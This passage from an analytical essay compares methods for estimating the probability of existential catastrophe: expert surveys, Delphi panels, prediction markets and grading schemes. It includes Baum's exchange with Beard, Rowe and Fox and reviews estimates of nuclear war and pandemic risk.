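The choice between mean and median also matters. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 550 people about the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, and the 170 who replied gave a mean probability of 18% for an existential catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%. The groups and questions differed, but comparing a mean with a median could by itself produce a gap of this size. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 72%, their median is 5% and their mean is 18%.

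Medians also don't combine in the way that probabilities should. Suppose three people estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI and the chance that it would then cause extinction:

| | AI is built | Extinction if it is | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second person | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Third person | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% |

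Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 5%, but the median of people's own conclusions is 1%. A survey's author could honestly report either figure, so readers need to know which one they are seeing.

Alexey Turchin objects to any use of the median date for the arrival of advanced AI, arguing that safety planners should prepare for the earliest plausible date. This is a sensible rule for deciding how early to take precautions, but it doesn't give a better estimate of when AI will arrive.

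Beard and colleagues gave surveys a medium grade for rigour and a low one for uncertainty. They praised the statistical care of Grace and colleagues, but said that many other surveys were run with little attention to who took part or how to report uncertainty.

### Weighting experts by their record

A simple survey counts everyone equally, while Roger Cooke's "classical" method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers are already known or easy to find out. For instance, a volcanologist might give ranges for the sizes of past eruptions, and she would get more weight if her ranges were narrow and usually contained the right answer.

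Suppose three experts estimate a risk at 1%, 5% and 20%. The simple average is 8.7%. If Cooke's method gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10% based on their answers to test questions, the weighted average is 4.1%. Several studies have found that Cooke's method gives better predictions than a simple average.

Suitable test questions are hard to find for existential risk, because nobody knows whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Beard and colleagues therefore gave weighted aggregation worse grades than simple surveys, even though it does better elsewhere.

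Beard, Rowe and Fox discuss two other ways of choosing weights. Experts can rate one another, but these ratings are often almost meaningless. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall, who studied future sea level rise, asked experts the same question twice, two years apart, without showing them their earlier answers. Experts who answer consistently might deserve more weight, but an expert could also change her answer because she had learned something.

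The Good Judgement Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited more than 2,000 people to predict world events and identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did consistently well. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.2², or 0.04.

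Beard and colleagues note that the superforecasters' advantage shrank for predictions more than a year ahead. The score is also a poor measure of skill with tiny probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01% scores almost exactly zero. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but it would take a huge number of questions to show who was right.

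### Delphi and other ways of improving answers

"Enhanced solicitation" covers attempts to improve experts' answers before, during or after questioning. Training can help beforehand, and in one study an hour of instruction in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts. During questioning, an interviewer can make an extreme event easier to think about, as Manheim did when he asked disease experts what a pathogen would need in order to kill a billion people.

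The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is the best-known way to improve experts' answers after they have given them. A panel of experts answers a set of questions. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it. The experts can revise their answers after reading what others wrote, and the process repeats at least once more.

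Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to dominate, and exchanging reasons lets an engineer learn from an ecologist. Beard and colleagues rated enhanced solicitation between medium and high for rigour. Its main drawback is the time and expertise needed to convene a panel and run the rounds properly.

Agreement at the end doesn't prove the panel is right. Some experts may give in to avoid the extra work of defending an unusual answer, and the organisers' choice of panel may largely determine the result. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to reduce the pressure to agree. Participants discuss their differences directly but submit final estimates anonymously, and they don't have to reach a consensus.

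A Delphi panel may also fail to agree. Rowe and Beard describe a 2014 study by Anthony Cousien and colleagues, who asked experts for the probabilities that hepatitis C patients would die or move from one stage of the disease to another. The answers differed so much that the experts never reached a consensus. The lack of consensus looked like a failure in public health, but Rowe and Beard think a similar result would be useful in existential risk research, where people are often too confident. They have a good point, because a policymaker who sees a wide spread of answers has reason not to rely on any one of them.

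Beard and colleagues found no Delphi study that had produced a probability of existential risk. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues had used the technique to identify emerging issues in biotechnology rather than to estimate probabilities. Other forms of enhanced solicitation had produced estimates, including an unpublished set of superforecasts of nuclear war. The recommendation to use Delphi more widely therefore depends on the method's reputation in other fields. It is reasonable to expect a panel that exchanges reasons to do better than a hurried poll at a conference, but nobody had shown this for extinction.

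### Prediction markets that cannot pay out

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance of the event. Traders with better information can make money by correcting the price. Beard and colleagues cite a market that did well at predicting whether physicists would find the Higgs boson.

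Nobody could use the winnings from a bet on extinction, so even a trader certain that everyone will die has no reason to buy such a contract. Its price would be close to zero whatever people believed.

Long delays also distort prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity still exists in 80 years. At 3% interest, a trader could turn about 9 cents into $1 in that time, so she would pay no more than about 9 cents for the contract even if she were sure of survival. Beard and colleagues suggest that a philanthropist could compensate traders for inflation and lost investment returns. This would address the delay, but traders who bet on extinction still couldn't collect if they were right.

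The forecasting website Metaculus, which uses points instead of money, has a question on whether humans will go extinct by 2100. The median answer from 96 participants in February 2018 was 1%, according to Rowe and Beard. Metaculus acknowledges that it cannot award points for this question and asks people to answer in good faith. Without that reward, the question is closer to an opinion survey than to a market.

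Robin Hanson proposed trading something that would be valuable in a catastrophe, such as a place in a survival shelter. People who thought a disaster was likely would pay more for one. But a shelter place is worth something only if the people inside survive, so the price would be a better measure of the risk of collapse than of extinction.

Toby Ord suggested markets in related events that traders would survive, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit or a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. These could work as ordinary markets if the deadline were fairly near. The asteroid market would be more informative about extinction, because geometry relates the chance of a pass to the chance of an impact, while no similar calculation relates a single terrorist bomb to human extinction.

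### Weak estimates that stay in circulation

The grades can help a researcher choose a method, but readers can't use them to decide which published number to trust. Beard and colleagues considered their finding about how well methods are implemented more important than the grades. They say that in many cases researchers still cite claims that come from poor uses of a method, even though better ones are available.

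They support this with examples rather than a count of citations, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. One example is Robert Decker's estimate of how often supereruptions happen. Existential risk researchers cite it widely, although it is higher than most other estimates and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Pisani's working paper is an even clearer case, because it is unavailable and nobody can check its calculation.

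Beard and colleagues also found that authors often failed to explain their reasoning or report their uncertainty, even when this would have taken almost no extra work. They think the main reasons are reputational, since admitting uncertainty may make an author look less credible and explaining the reasoning makes it easier for others to find a mistake.

Manheim's interviews provide a little support for this explanation. The disease experts he spoke to would not let him quote them because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations. But these experts were avoiding the subject altogether, whereas the authors in the review published their numbers. Some of those authors may have given a rough figure in passing, without expecting anyone to rely on it.

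Reputation also doesn't fully explain why other people repeat the weak estimates. Part of the reason may be that, as Beard and colleagues observe, audiences respond at least as well to an overconfident survey of a few experts as to a careful one that admits its uncertainty. A single number is also easier to quote than a wide range with conditions. If so, better methods won't be enough unless the people who cite estimates also change their habits.

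Beard, Rowe and Fox want researchers to use structured methods more often. They suggest Delphi or IDEA for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, and a more structured way of combining expert opinion about AI. They also want authors to state their methods and uncertainty clearly, at least in work for other researchers, and cite the IPCC's separate statements of likelihood and confidence as a good example. Finally, they ask researchers to check how an estimate was made before repeating it or using it in further calculations.

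Small groups could adopt the advice on reporting and checking immediately, since it requires no expert panel or new model. Following it would also have revealed several problems in the earlier literature. A reader who looked up Stern's 10%, for example, would have learned that it came from a discussion of discount rates.

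## The exchange with Baum and the reliability of the grades

Seth Baum, who had co-written several of the fault-tree studies that Beard, Rowe and Fox discussed, replied to their review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), in the journal *Futures*. He summarised the reply on the website of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he directs. He called the review excellent and added that an estimate of the probability has to include an analysis of severity, that better methods take more work, and that a number matters only when it could affect a decision.

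Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed, but they raised concerns about the definition of "existential catastrophe" and thought researchers could do better without much extra work. Readers can check the claim about extra work against the published grades, but that check is only as reliable as the grades, and the 2018 working paper had graded several of the same methods very differently.

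### Severity is part of the probability

In their review, Beard and colleagues had described the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and said they would examine only the methods for estimating the probability. Baum's objection is that the two can't be separated so neatly. An event counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is at least as severe as some minimum, so severity helps to determine the probability:

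P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war. P₂ is the probability that the harm reaches the minimum if the event happens. To find P₂, an analyst needs a probability distribution for the event's severity and has to work out how much of it lies above the minimum.

Expected severity alone doesn't show whether a risk could cause extinction. Suppose one disease would certainly kill 1% of humanity, while another has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of killing nobody. Both have the same expected number of deaths, but only the second could cause extinction.

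P₁ and P₂ also require different kinds of evidence. For nuclear war, P₁ depends on factors such as crises and false alarms, while P₂ depends on whether the survivors could grow food and keep order. Researchers have often studied one much more closely than the other. In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) surveyed the literature on asteroid collisions and found that it focused mainly on physical and environmental effects, although researchers recognised the human consequences as a major uncertainty. Some possible consequences were missing, such as an asteroid explosion that inadvertently causes a nuclear war. The reputation of asteroids as the hazard with the best evidence is therefore deserved mainly for P₁.

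Baum also discusses two complications: catastrophes that happen at different speeds and catastrophes that happen at the same time. The formula suits an asteroid impact better than climate change, which has no single moment when the initial event occurs. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) describes a continuing dispute over whether climate change is a grave threat to civilisation or a relatively mild one. Better temperature forecasts would only partly settle this dispute, because it is about severity. Simultaneous catastrophes are a problem because civilisation might survive either a war or a pandemic alone, but not both at once.

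### Where to put the threshold

Scholars have proposed very different minimums for a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* cites Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation, which uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The covid-19 pandemic passed the lower threshold but fell far short of the higher one.

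Baum usually sets the minimum at the collapse of modern global civilisation. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2019), he notes that some people in the field focus on extinction and often call that "existential risk". But when he announced his reply, he called existential catastrophe "roughly synonymous" with global catastrophe. He also thought Beard and colleagues had set their minimum at the collapse of civilisation, but their definition was looser and, strictly speaking, had no minimum.

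The choice of threshold affects both the size of the estimate and which evidence is relevant. Humans have survived about 200,000 years of natural hazards, which is some evidence that such hazards rarely cause extinction. It is much weaker evidence about how often they would cause a modern civilisation to collapse, because no such civilisation existed for nearly all of that time.

An analyst may also be unsure how much damage it would take to cross a threshold she has already chosen. Suppose she gives nuclear war a 10% chance this century. She thinks such a war would have a 40% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, a 15% chance of killing at least half and a 3% chance of killing at least nine-tenths. She wants the probability of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but doesn't know the minimum death toll that would cause one. She gives a 50% chance that the minimum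 is nine-tenths of humanity, a 30% chance that it is half and a 20% chance that it is a tenth.

If she uses only the threshold she considers most likely, P₂ is 3% and the existential risk is 0.3%. If she weights all three by their probability, P₂ is 0.5 × 3% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.2 × 40%, or 14%, and the risk is 1.4%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that civilisation is fragile, which she thinks is unlikely. Studying how societies recover from disasters might therefore change her estimate more than another study of how wars begin.

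In their rejoinder, Beard and colleagues questioned the term "existential catastrophe", pointing out that it can be both normative and non-normative. It can express a judgement about what would be bad as well as describe what happens. "Everyone dies" is a description, but many philosophers define an existential catastrophe as the loss of most of humanity's potential, and people have to decide what that potential is and how much of it a given future would lose. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might qualify even if nobody died when it was established. Two analysts could therefore agree on the probability of every possible future and still disagree about the probability of existential catastrophe.

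This complicates Baum's formula but does not refute it. A threshold can be a value judgement as long as the analyst states it. But the definition greatly affects what people conclude from the result. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that existential catastrophes could be so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability might have a very high expected value. That argument is much weaker for a collapse from which people recover within two centuries. An author who estimates the chance of any collapse and then uses the argument about lost potential has changed the definition halfway through.

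### Whether better methods cost more

Baum found that the methods with good grades for rigour, uncertainty and utility tended to have bad grades for accessibility. He concluded that a better analysis generally requires a larger investment.

Converting the 2020 grades to numbers shows roughly how strong the pattern is. Very Low counts as 0, Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, and a mixed grade such as Low/medium falls halfway between. The quality score in the table is the sum of the numbers for rigour, uncertainty and utility.

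| Method | Quality (0 to 9) | Accessibility (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting large-scale models | 9 | 0 |
| Bayesian networks | 7.5 | 1 |
| Enhanced solicitation | 6.5 | 1 |
| Fault trees | 5 | 2 |
| Aggregated opinion surveys | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction markets | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted aggregation | 3.5 | 1 |
| Extrapolation and toy models | 3 | 3 |
| Individual subjective opinion | 2.5 | 3 |
| Analytical approaches | 0 | 3 |

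The correlation between the two columns is about −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The scores were calculated for this comparison and are not part of the 2020 review. They also treat the steps of an ordinal scale as equal, although the gap between Very Low and Low may differ in size from the gap between Medium and High. A correlation based only on the order of the methods is almost the same, at −0.85. Without the methods at the top and bottom of the table, the correlation is weaker, at −0.74.

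Weighted aggregation is the clear exception. It is hard to use, but Beard and colleagues thought it no better than a simple survey on any criterion. Without it, the correlation strengthens to −0.94. Extra work therefore doesn't automatically produce a better estimate. A group could spend months devising test questions for experts and gain nothing if skill on those questions is unrelated to skill at estimating extinction risk.

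This pattern could also appear even if effort did not improve quality. Researchers have little reason to use a method that is both difficult and poor, and if a method were both easy and excellent, they would soon abandon the others. The methods still in use would then show a trade-off only because the others had dropped out. Weighted aggregation fits this explanation, since it was the one difficult method with poor grades and nobody in the field used it. Alternatively, the graders may have been inclined to trust elaborate methods, since the same people graded both quality and accessibility.

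In the rejoinder, Beard and colleagues accepted that there was a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but held that researchers could easily improve on both because there was "low hanging fruit" in how people choose and apply methods. In their original review, for example, they noted that people making subjective estimates often attach vague language to a precise number when they could state how uncertain they are. They also thought that setting out one's reasoning more carefully might make it easier to reach a final judgement.

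The two positions are compatible. Baum's trade-off applies to a researcher who already uses a method as well as she can and has to switch to a more demanding one to improve. Beard and colleagues were describing people who could still make better use of the method they had. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, for example, could have taken a few minutes to try a range of values for the chance that a pandemic causes an existential catastrophe, instead of a single guess.

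But easy improvements mostly make an estimate's weaknesses clearer and seldom supply the missing evidence. Narrowing that range would require studying how diseases spread to isolated populations and how societies cope with mass death, which could take years. Better forecasting can also be slow to achieve, and the Good Judgement Project took four years to assemble its team of superforecasters.

### When a number could change a decision

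Baum's last point was that risks do not always need to be quantified. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. He also observed that people often make important decisions about these risks without using numbers, and that they may learn more from the underlying analysis than from the figure it produces.

As with the thresholds Tonn and Stiefel discussed, a more precise estimate helps only if the threshold for action falls within the range of credible estimates. For example, a government that would pay for a programme at any yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 gains nothing by narrowing a range that already lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

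But few actions have no downside, because nearly all of them cost money that could be spent elsewhere. Beard and colleagues had argued in 2020 that society has to set priorities among risks and weigh one risk against another, and that both tasks require quantification. They gave the example of technologies that can do both harm and good. Research on altered flu viruses might help people prepare for a pandemic or might cause one, and it is hard to see how a government could weigh those possibilities without some idea of how large each is.

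The rejoinder replied that context determines which kinds of claim are appropriate. In their 2018 working paper, Rowe and Beard had already noted that some organisations that work under great uncertainty, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, prefer less quantified assessments. They suggested that readers might treat a precise probability only as a general guide to which risks differ by orders of magnitude. They also thought a wide range could justify action on its own. They argued that a policymaker who sees an estimate between 0.001% and 7% a year for accidental nuclear war should pay more attention to it, rather than ignore it because nobody seems to know anything, since experts can't rule out a very high risk.

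They were less satisfied with ranking catastrophes only by their worst outcomes. This avoids probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched route to extinction the same priority as a likely one, since all extinctions are presumably equally bad. Anyone choosing between ways to prevent extinction therefore needs at least a rough idea of how likely each route is. On this point, Baum's advice is more useful for deciding how much analysis to do than whether to do any.

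### The 2018 and 2020 grades side by side

Rowe and Beard's 2018 working paper included a table grading eight methods. Six of them have a fairly close counterpart in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, the 2020 review. In each cell below, the 2018 grade comes first and the 2020 grade second.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Simplicity, then accessibility | Communication, then utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
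| Extrapolation (2020: with toy models) | High → Low | Low → Low | High → High | Medium → Low |
| Individual opinion | Low → Low/medium | High → Very low | High → High | High → Low |
| Simple surveys | Medium → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium* | High → Low |
| Cooke's classical approach (2020: weighted aggregation) | High → Low/medium | High → Low | Medium → Low | Medium → Low |
| Delphi (2020: enhanced solicitation) | High → High/medium | High → Medium* | Low → Low | High → Medium* |
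| Prediction markets | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low | Medium → Medium* | Medium → Low |

Of the 24 grades, eight stayed the same, fifteen fell and one rose by half a step. The two remaining entries from 2018 have no single counterpart in the later review. It split up the first, "modelling" in general, and discussed the second, superforecasting, partly as a way of weighting forecasters and partly as a way of training them.

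The order of the methods changed too much between 2018 and 2020 for stricter grading alone to explain the new grades. In 2018 extrapolation shared the top grade for rigour with Delphi and Cooke's approach, but in 2020 it had the lowest grade of the six. Individual opinion fell three steps for handling uncertainty, from a share of the top grade to last place. The 2018 scale had no grade below Low, which can explain only one of those steps.

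Changes in the criteria explain much of the rest. In 2018, rigour meant mainly how arbitrary a probability was and how far the method used scientific techniques to make it accurate. Extrapolating from counts of past events does well by that standard. In 2020, rigour depended more on using a broad range of information and being easy to update. Extrapolation does worse on both, since it usually relies on one kind of record, and Beard and colleagues thought that a frequentist approach requires recalculating the probability from scratch when new evidence arrives. They also graded extrapolation together with toy models, whose inputs are often less reliable than a simple count.

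The change in the definition of handling uncertainty particularly disadvantaged individual opinion. In 2018 a method earned credit if it could produce useful results when uncertainty was high, and a person can always give a number, however little she knows. The 2020 criterion dropped this and covered only measuring uncertainty and overcoming bias, which an unexplained opinion does poorly. But the 2018 definition had also covered identifying and measuring uncertainty, so High was a generous grade for individual opinion even then.

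All six methods received lower grades in the last column than in 2018, when it covered how easily people could communicate and use the results. The later criterion also covered credibility with scientists and insight into how to manage the risk.

New definitions don't explain the drop in grades for Cooke's classical approach nearly as well. It went from High to Low/medium for rigour and from High to Low for uncertainty, although it measures both experts' accuracy and the width of their ranges. Rowe and Beard had already written in 2018 that it was not well suited to existential risk. They seem to have graded its general merits in the first table and its usefulness for existential risk in the second. The 2020 category also included weaker techniques, such as having experts rate one another, which may have lowered the grades.

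The trade-off Baum identified is also much weaker in the earlier table. The same arithmetic on all eight methods gives a correlation of only −0.44 between simplicity and the sum of the other grades. This is partly because simple results are easy to communicate, so one of the 2018 measures of quality overlapped with simplicity. Without that measure, the correlation is −0.56. Neither correlation is precise with so few methods, but a reader in 2018 would have had much less reason to think that better methods are less convenient.

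The grades for ease of use changed least, with four of the six staying the same. Of the six methods, Delphi and related methods had the highest or joint highest grade for rigour, uncertainty and usefulness in both tables. The recommendation to use structured elicitation more often therefore holds under either set of definitions, but it still relies on the judgement of largely the same reviewers, since Rowe and Beard co-wrote both papers.

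### Grades that no outcome can correct

Mistakes in grading estimates of extinction risk are hard to discover because there are no results to check the grades against. In medicine, by contrast, researchers can check whether findings with high grades hold up better in later trials than findings with low grades. If they don't, something is wrong with the grading.

Cooke's method shows how much the grades depend on the grader's judgement. The method has a good record in other fields, but Beard and colleagues graded it below ordinary surveys for rigour because they doubted that its success would carry over to existential risk. They may well be right, but no result is likely to show whether they are.

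Testing whether different graders agree would be easier. Several groups could independently grade the same methods using the same definitions. The 2020 review mentions at least two disagreements among its own evaluators. Some rated weighted aggregation slightly higher than its grade in the final table, and they differed over how long it takes to run a reasonable survey. Publishing each evaluator's grades would show whether such disagreements were common. However, agreement would show only that evaluators understand the criteria in the same way, and evaluators from the same small field could all make the same mistakes.

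Researchers could also run a partial test of accuracy on less extreme events. They might take a thousand-year record of floods, show analysts only a hundred years of it, and ask them to use different methods to estimate the largest flood in the rest. If extrapolation repeatedly did better than a panel of experts, the Low grade for extrapolation's rigour would look doubtful, at least for natural hazards. The test would not cover the step from a very large disaster to extinction.

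### Schemes with explicit scoring rules

The 2020 criteria list what graders should consider but do not specify when a grade should be Medium rather than High. Other fields have developed more explicit grading schemes.

Medical researchers widely use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for specified reasons, such as biased studies, inconsistent results, imprecise results, or patients who differ from those the question is about. They can also raise it for specified reasons, such as a very large effect. Readers who disagree with the final rating can see which step they would have taken differently.

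GRADE would be of limited use for existential risk because nearly every estimate would fall into the lowest category. There are no trials of extinction, and all the evidence concerns events that differ from the one in question. These low grades would be a fair warning to policymakers, but they wouldn't help anyone distinguish a careful estimate from a careless one.

NUSAP, which the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed for uncertain science in policy debates, is a better fit. Its name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The last of these is a record of how a number came about, and analysts score it with a table called a pedigree matrix. A typical matrix has several columns, two of which look roughly like this:

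| Score | Empirical basis | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large sample of direct measurements | Comparison with independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | Small sample of direct measurements | Comparison with independent measurements of a related quantity |
| 2 | Modelled or derived data | Comparison with measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Educated guess | Weak or indirect check |
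| 0 | Crude speculation | No check |

An analyst can score each input separately. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, the yearly chance that American research causes a pandemic might get 2 for its empirical basis, since it came from a consultancy's analysis. The one in ten thousand chance that such a pandemic causes an existential catastrophe would get at most 1 for its empirical basis and 0 for validation. The 2020 table gives toy models a single Low grade, which doesn't show this difference.

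Two people could still disagree about whether a number is an educated guess or crude speculation. But a disagreement about one input and one line of the matrix is easier to resolve than one about whether a whole method deserves Low or Medium. Averaging the scores could mislead analysts, however. If an estimate is the product of four numbers that score 4, 4, 4 and 0, the average score is 3, even though the estimate is no better supported than its worst input.

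The IPCC's scheme, which both reviews recommend, falls between these and an informal grade. Its likelihood terms have numerical definitions, from "virtually certain" for at least 99% to "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%, but its confidence ratings are qualitative judgements. To use the scheme for existential risk, researchers would need to extend the bottom of the likelihood scale. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% chance of extinction and a one in a billion chance, and people often disagree about where in that range a risk falls.

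## Official and single-hazard reviews of nuclear war, pandemic and other estimates

Reviewers who study a single hazard can focus on the evidence for it, whereas a grade for a whole method has to cover very different hazards. The US government has funded some single-hazard reviews because it has to plan for particular disasters. Official reviewers are most willing to publish a probability for natural hazards and least willing when the risk depends on human decisions.

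### Nuclear war estimates under closer inspection

In 2008, Hellman published an estimate of the risk of nuclear war and called for prestigious scientific and engineering bodies to study how often deterrence could be expected to fail. Two large projects later examined the subject, but neither the editor of the first nor the committee behind the second gave a figure.

The first was *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a 2021 volume from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. James Scouras wanted a sounder basis for assessing the risk, and his contributors examined four approaches to estimating the likelihood of nuclear war: case studies of close calls, expert elicitation, probabilistic risk assessment (the engineering approach that includes fault trees) and complex systems theory, which studies how many interacting parts can produce behaviour that is hard to predict from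 any one of them.

In the opening chapter, *Framing the Questions*, Scouras called the existing estimates "of questionable validity" because they differ widely and rest on intuition or simple analysis. One of his main examples is a survey, published by Senator Richard Lugar's office in 2005, that asked for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0% to 100%. Lugar's office highlighted the mean, 29%, but not the standard deviation, about 26 percentage points. The survey didn't record anyone's reasoning, so nobody can explain why an unusual number of people chose an answer between 50% and 59%. Even academics have mostly cited the results uncritically.

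Scouras argues that most respondents must be wrong, because the true probability lies in only one part of that range. This assumes a single true probability. If a probability is a degree of belief, two people with different information can reasonably give different answers. But his practical conclusion holds on either view, since a mean of 29% doesn't represent a consensus if hardly anyone agrees.

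Unlike a forecast of extinction, this one has a known outcome, because the ten years ended in 2015 without a nuclear attack. That outcome favours a respondent who answered 1% over one who answered 50% by only about two to one, since the first gave it a 99% chance and the second a 50% chance. The lack of attacks is stronger evidence against the estimate of the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city at 10% to 20% a year. If he was right and the rate stayed constant, the chance of no such attack in the next 15 years was between about 4% and 21%.

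Explicit analyses also produced very different estimates. Scouras lists two analyses of nuclear terrorism. Matthew Bunn estimated a 29% chance within a decade, while John Mueller estimated less than one in a million for each attempt. Even if terrorists made a thousand attempts in a decade, Mueller's figure would imply a risk below 0.1%. Readers can look for the step where the two analyses diverge, which they can't do with unexplained opinions. Scouras notes that such opinions tend to be either 1% or 50%, which suggests that people can intuitively distinguish only "unlikely" from "could go either way".

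He also criticises the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster. Nobody has defined its scale, so five minutes to midnight need not mean twice the risk of ten. It also misses short crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which happened while the clock showed the danger falling.

Hellman, who wrote the chapter on probabilistic risk assessment, put the risk of deterrence failing at around 1% a year. That is near the top of the 0.2% to 1% range that Scouras quotes from the 2008 article for the use of at least one nuclear weapon. The same article gave a range of 0.02% to 0.5% for full-scale war, so "Hellman's estimate" is ambiguous unless the event is specified.

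Experts also disagree about what a nuclear war would do. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) wrote that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, "as is sometimes carelessly claimed". A later government report, discussed below, lists human extinction from severe ecological damage as a possible consequence. In the closing chapter of his volume, Scouras thinks the lack of knowledge about consequences is easier to address by analysis, but he doubts anyone will fund the research.

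### The National Academies' study for Congress

Hellman's proposal eventually led Congress to commission the second project. The defence authorisation act for 2020 required the Pentagon to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study risk analysis methods. The first resulting report was *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The study was not meant to include its own risk analysis, and although the committee discussed possible conflicts over roughly the next ten years, it did not try to estimate how large the risks were.

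The committee considered nine kinds of method. Some, such as probabilistic risk assessment, are versions of techniques in the general reviews, while others are specific to war. First-strike stability analysis, for example, compares what each side would gain by attacking first in a crisis, and game theory models the choices of opponents who try to anticipate each other. The committee concluded that different methods suit different situations and goals. Beard, Rowe and Fox reached a similar conclusion about existential risk in general.

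One of the nine methods, order-of-magnitude estimation, starts with extreme bounds on the probability and tries to narrow them. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 gives an upper bound. If the risk had been constant at 4% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years to 2022 would have been under 5%, so a constant risk much above 4% is hard to believe. But a constant risk of 1.6% a year, or about 80% over a century, would have left a 29% chance of avoiding nuclear war, so the record since 1945 can't rule it out. That record also provides no lower bound.

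Nuclear risk is harder to estimate than the risk of most engineering failures because opponents react to each other. The committee describes how India might position troops for a rapid incursion to deter Pakistan from sponsoring terrorist attacks. Pakistan might then threaten to use small nuclear weapons against those troops, and India might threaten a full nuclear strike in return. The chance of each step depends on what each government expects the other to do, so a change in either side's plans alters all of these probabilities.

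The National Academies committee thought the policy relevance of an overall estimate was unclear. It was more positive about narrower questions, such as the chance that a certain model of border detector will pick up a given level of radiation. Engineers can test a detector thousands of times. The committee also accepted that expert opinion is often the only information available on the larger questions, and thought analysts could, with some difficulty, adapt good elicitation practice from other fields.

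The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reported on the second phase, which examined how the US government uses such methods. The committee found many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. Officials commonly relied on what the committee calls "intelligence-informed leadership judgment", or planned for the worst or the most likely scenario. Intelligence agencies study what adversaries may do, but not how those actions would interact with American plans.

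Leadership judgement of this kind is an individual opinion supported by secret information about only one side of the interaction. The public version of the 2024 report omits some material, so a better estimate could exist in a restricted file. But the finding gives little support to the assumption that governments know the probability and academics are only guessing.

### Why the record of past pandemics may mislead

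*Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (Manheim, 2018) argued that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than either the historical record or earlier analyses suggest. Earlier analysts had reasoned that such pandemics must be rare because they hardly ever appear in the record, and concluded that natural pandemics deserve less attention than artificial ones. Manheim thought they had ignored both changes in the risk over time and biases in which events the record can contain, including the anthropic shadow.

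Pandemics illustrate the second problem. No natural pandemic has killed half of humanity in the past 1,000 years. If the yearly risk of one had been constant at 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 5%, so an analyst might treat 0.3% as a reasonable upper limit. But if she thinks that only the last 50 years, the age of mass air travel, resemble the present, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 6% a year, 20 times as high. The other 950 years are still evidence, but she has to decide how much weight to give them, and she can't determine that from the record alone.

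Medicine has also changed, so past outbreaks could exaggerate the present danger. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* makes this argument against a widely cited estimate that viral outbreaks kill an average of 3.3 million people a year. The paper points out that the estimate includes the 1918 influenza pandemic, which happened before antibiotics and raises the average almost tenfold. If the record had begun in 1921 instead of 1918, the average would have been under half a million.

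Manheim's argument therefore supports widening the range in both directions. Travel may make a pandemic spread faster, while vaccines and better hospitals may make it less deadly. The net effect could differ between a disease that kills a million people and one that threatens everybody.

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports Toby Ord's estimates that, over the next 100 years, a natural pandemic has a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an engineered one has a 3% chance. If the natural risk were ten times higher, the engineered risk would still be 30 times as large. Manheim's criticism could therefore change how much attention natural pandemics deserve without changing which of the two looks worse. The order would reverse only if the natural estimate were too low by a factor of more than 300, or if the engineered estimate were far too high, which is possible because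 even less evidence supports it.

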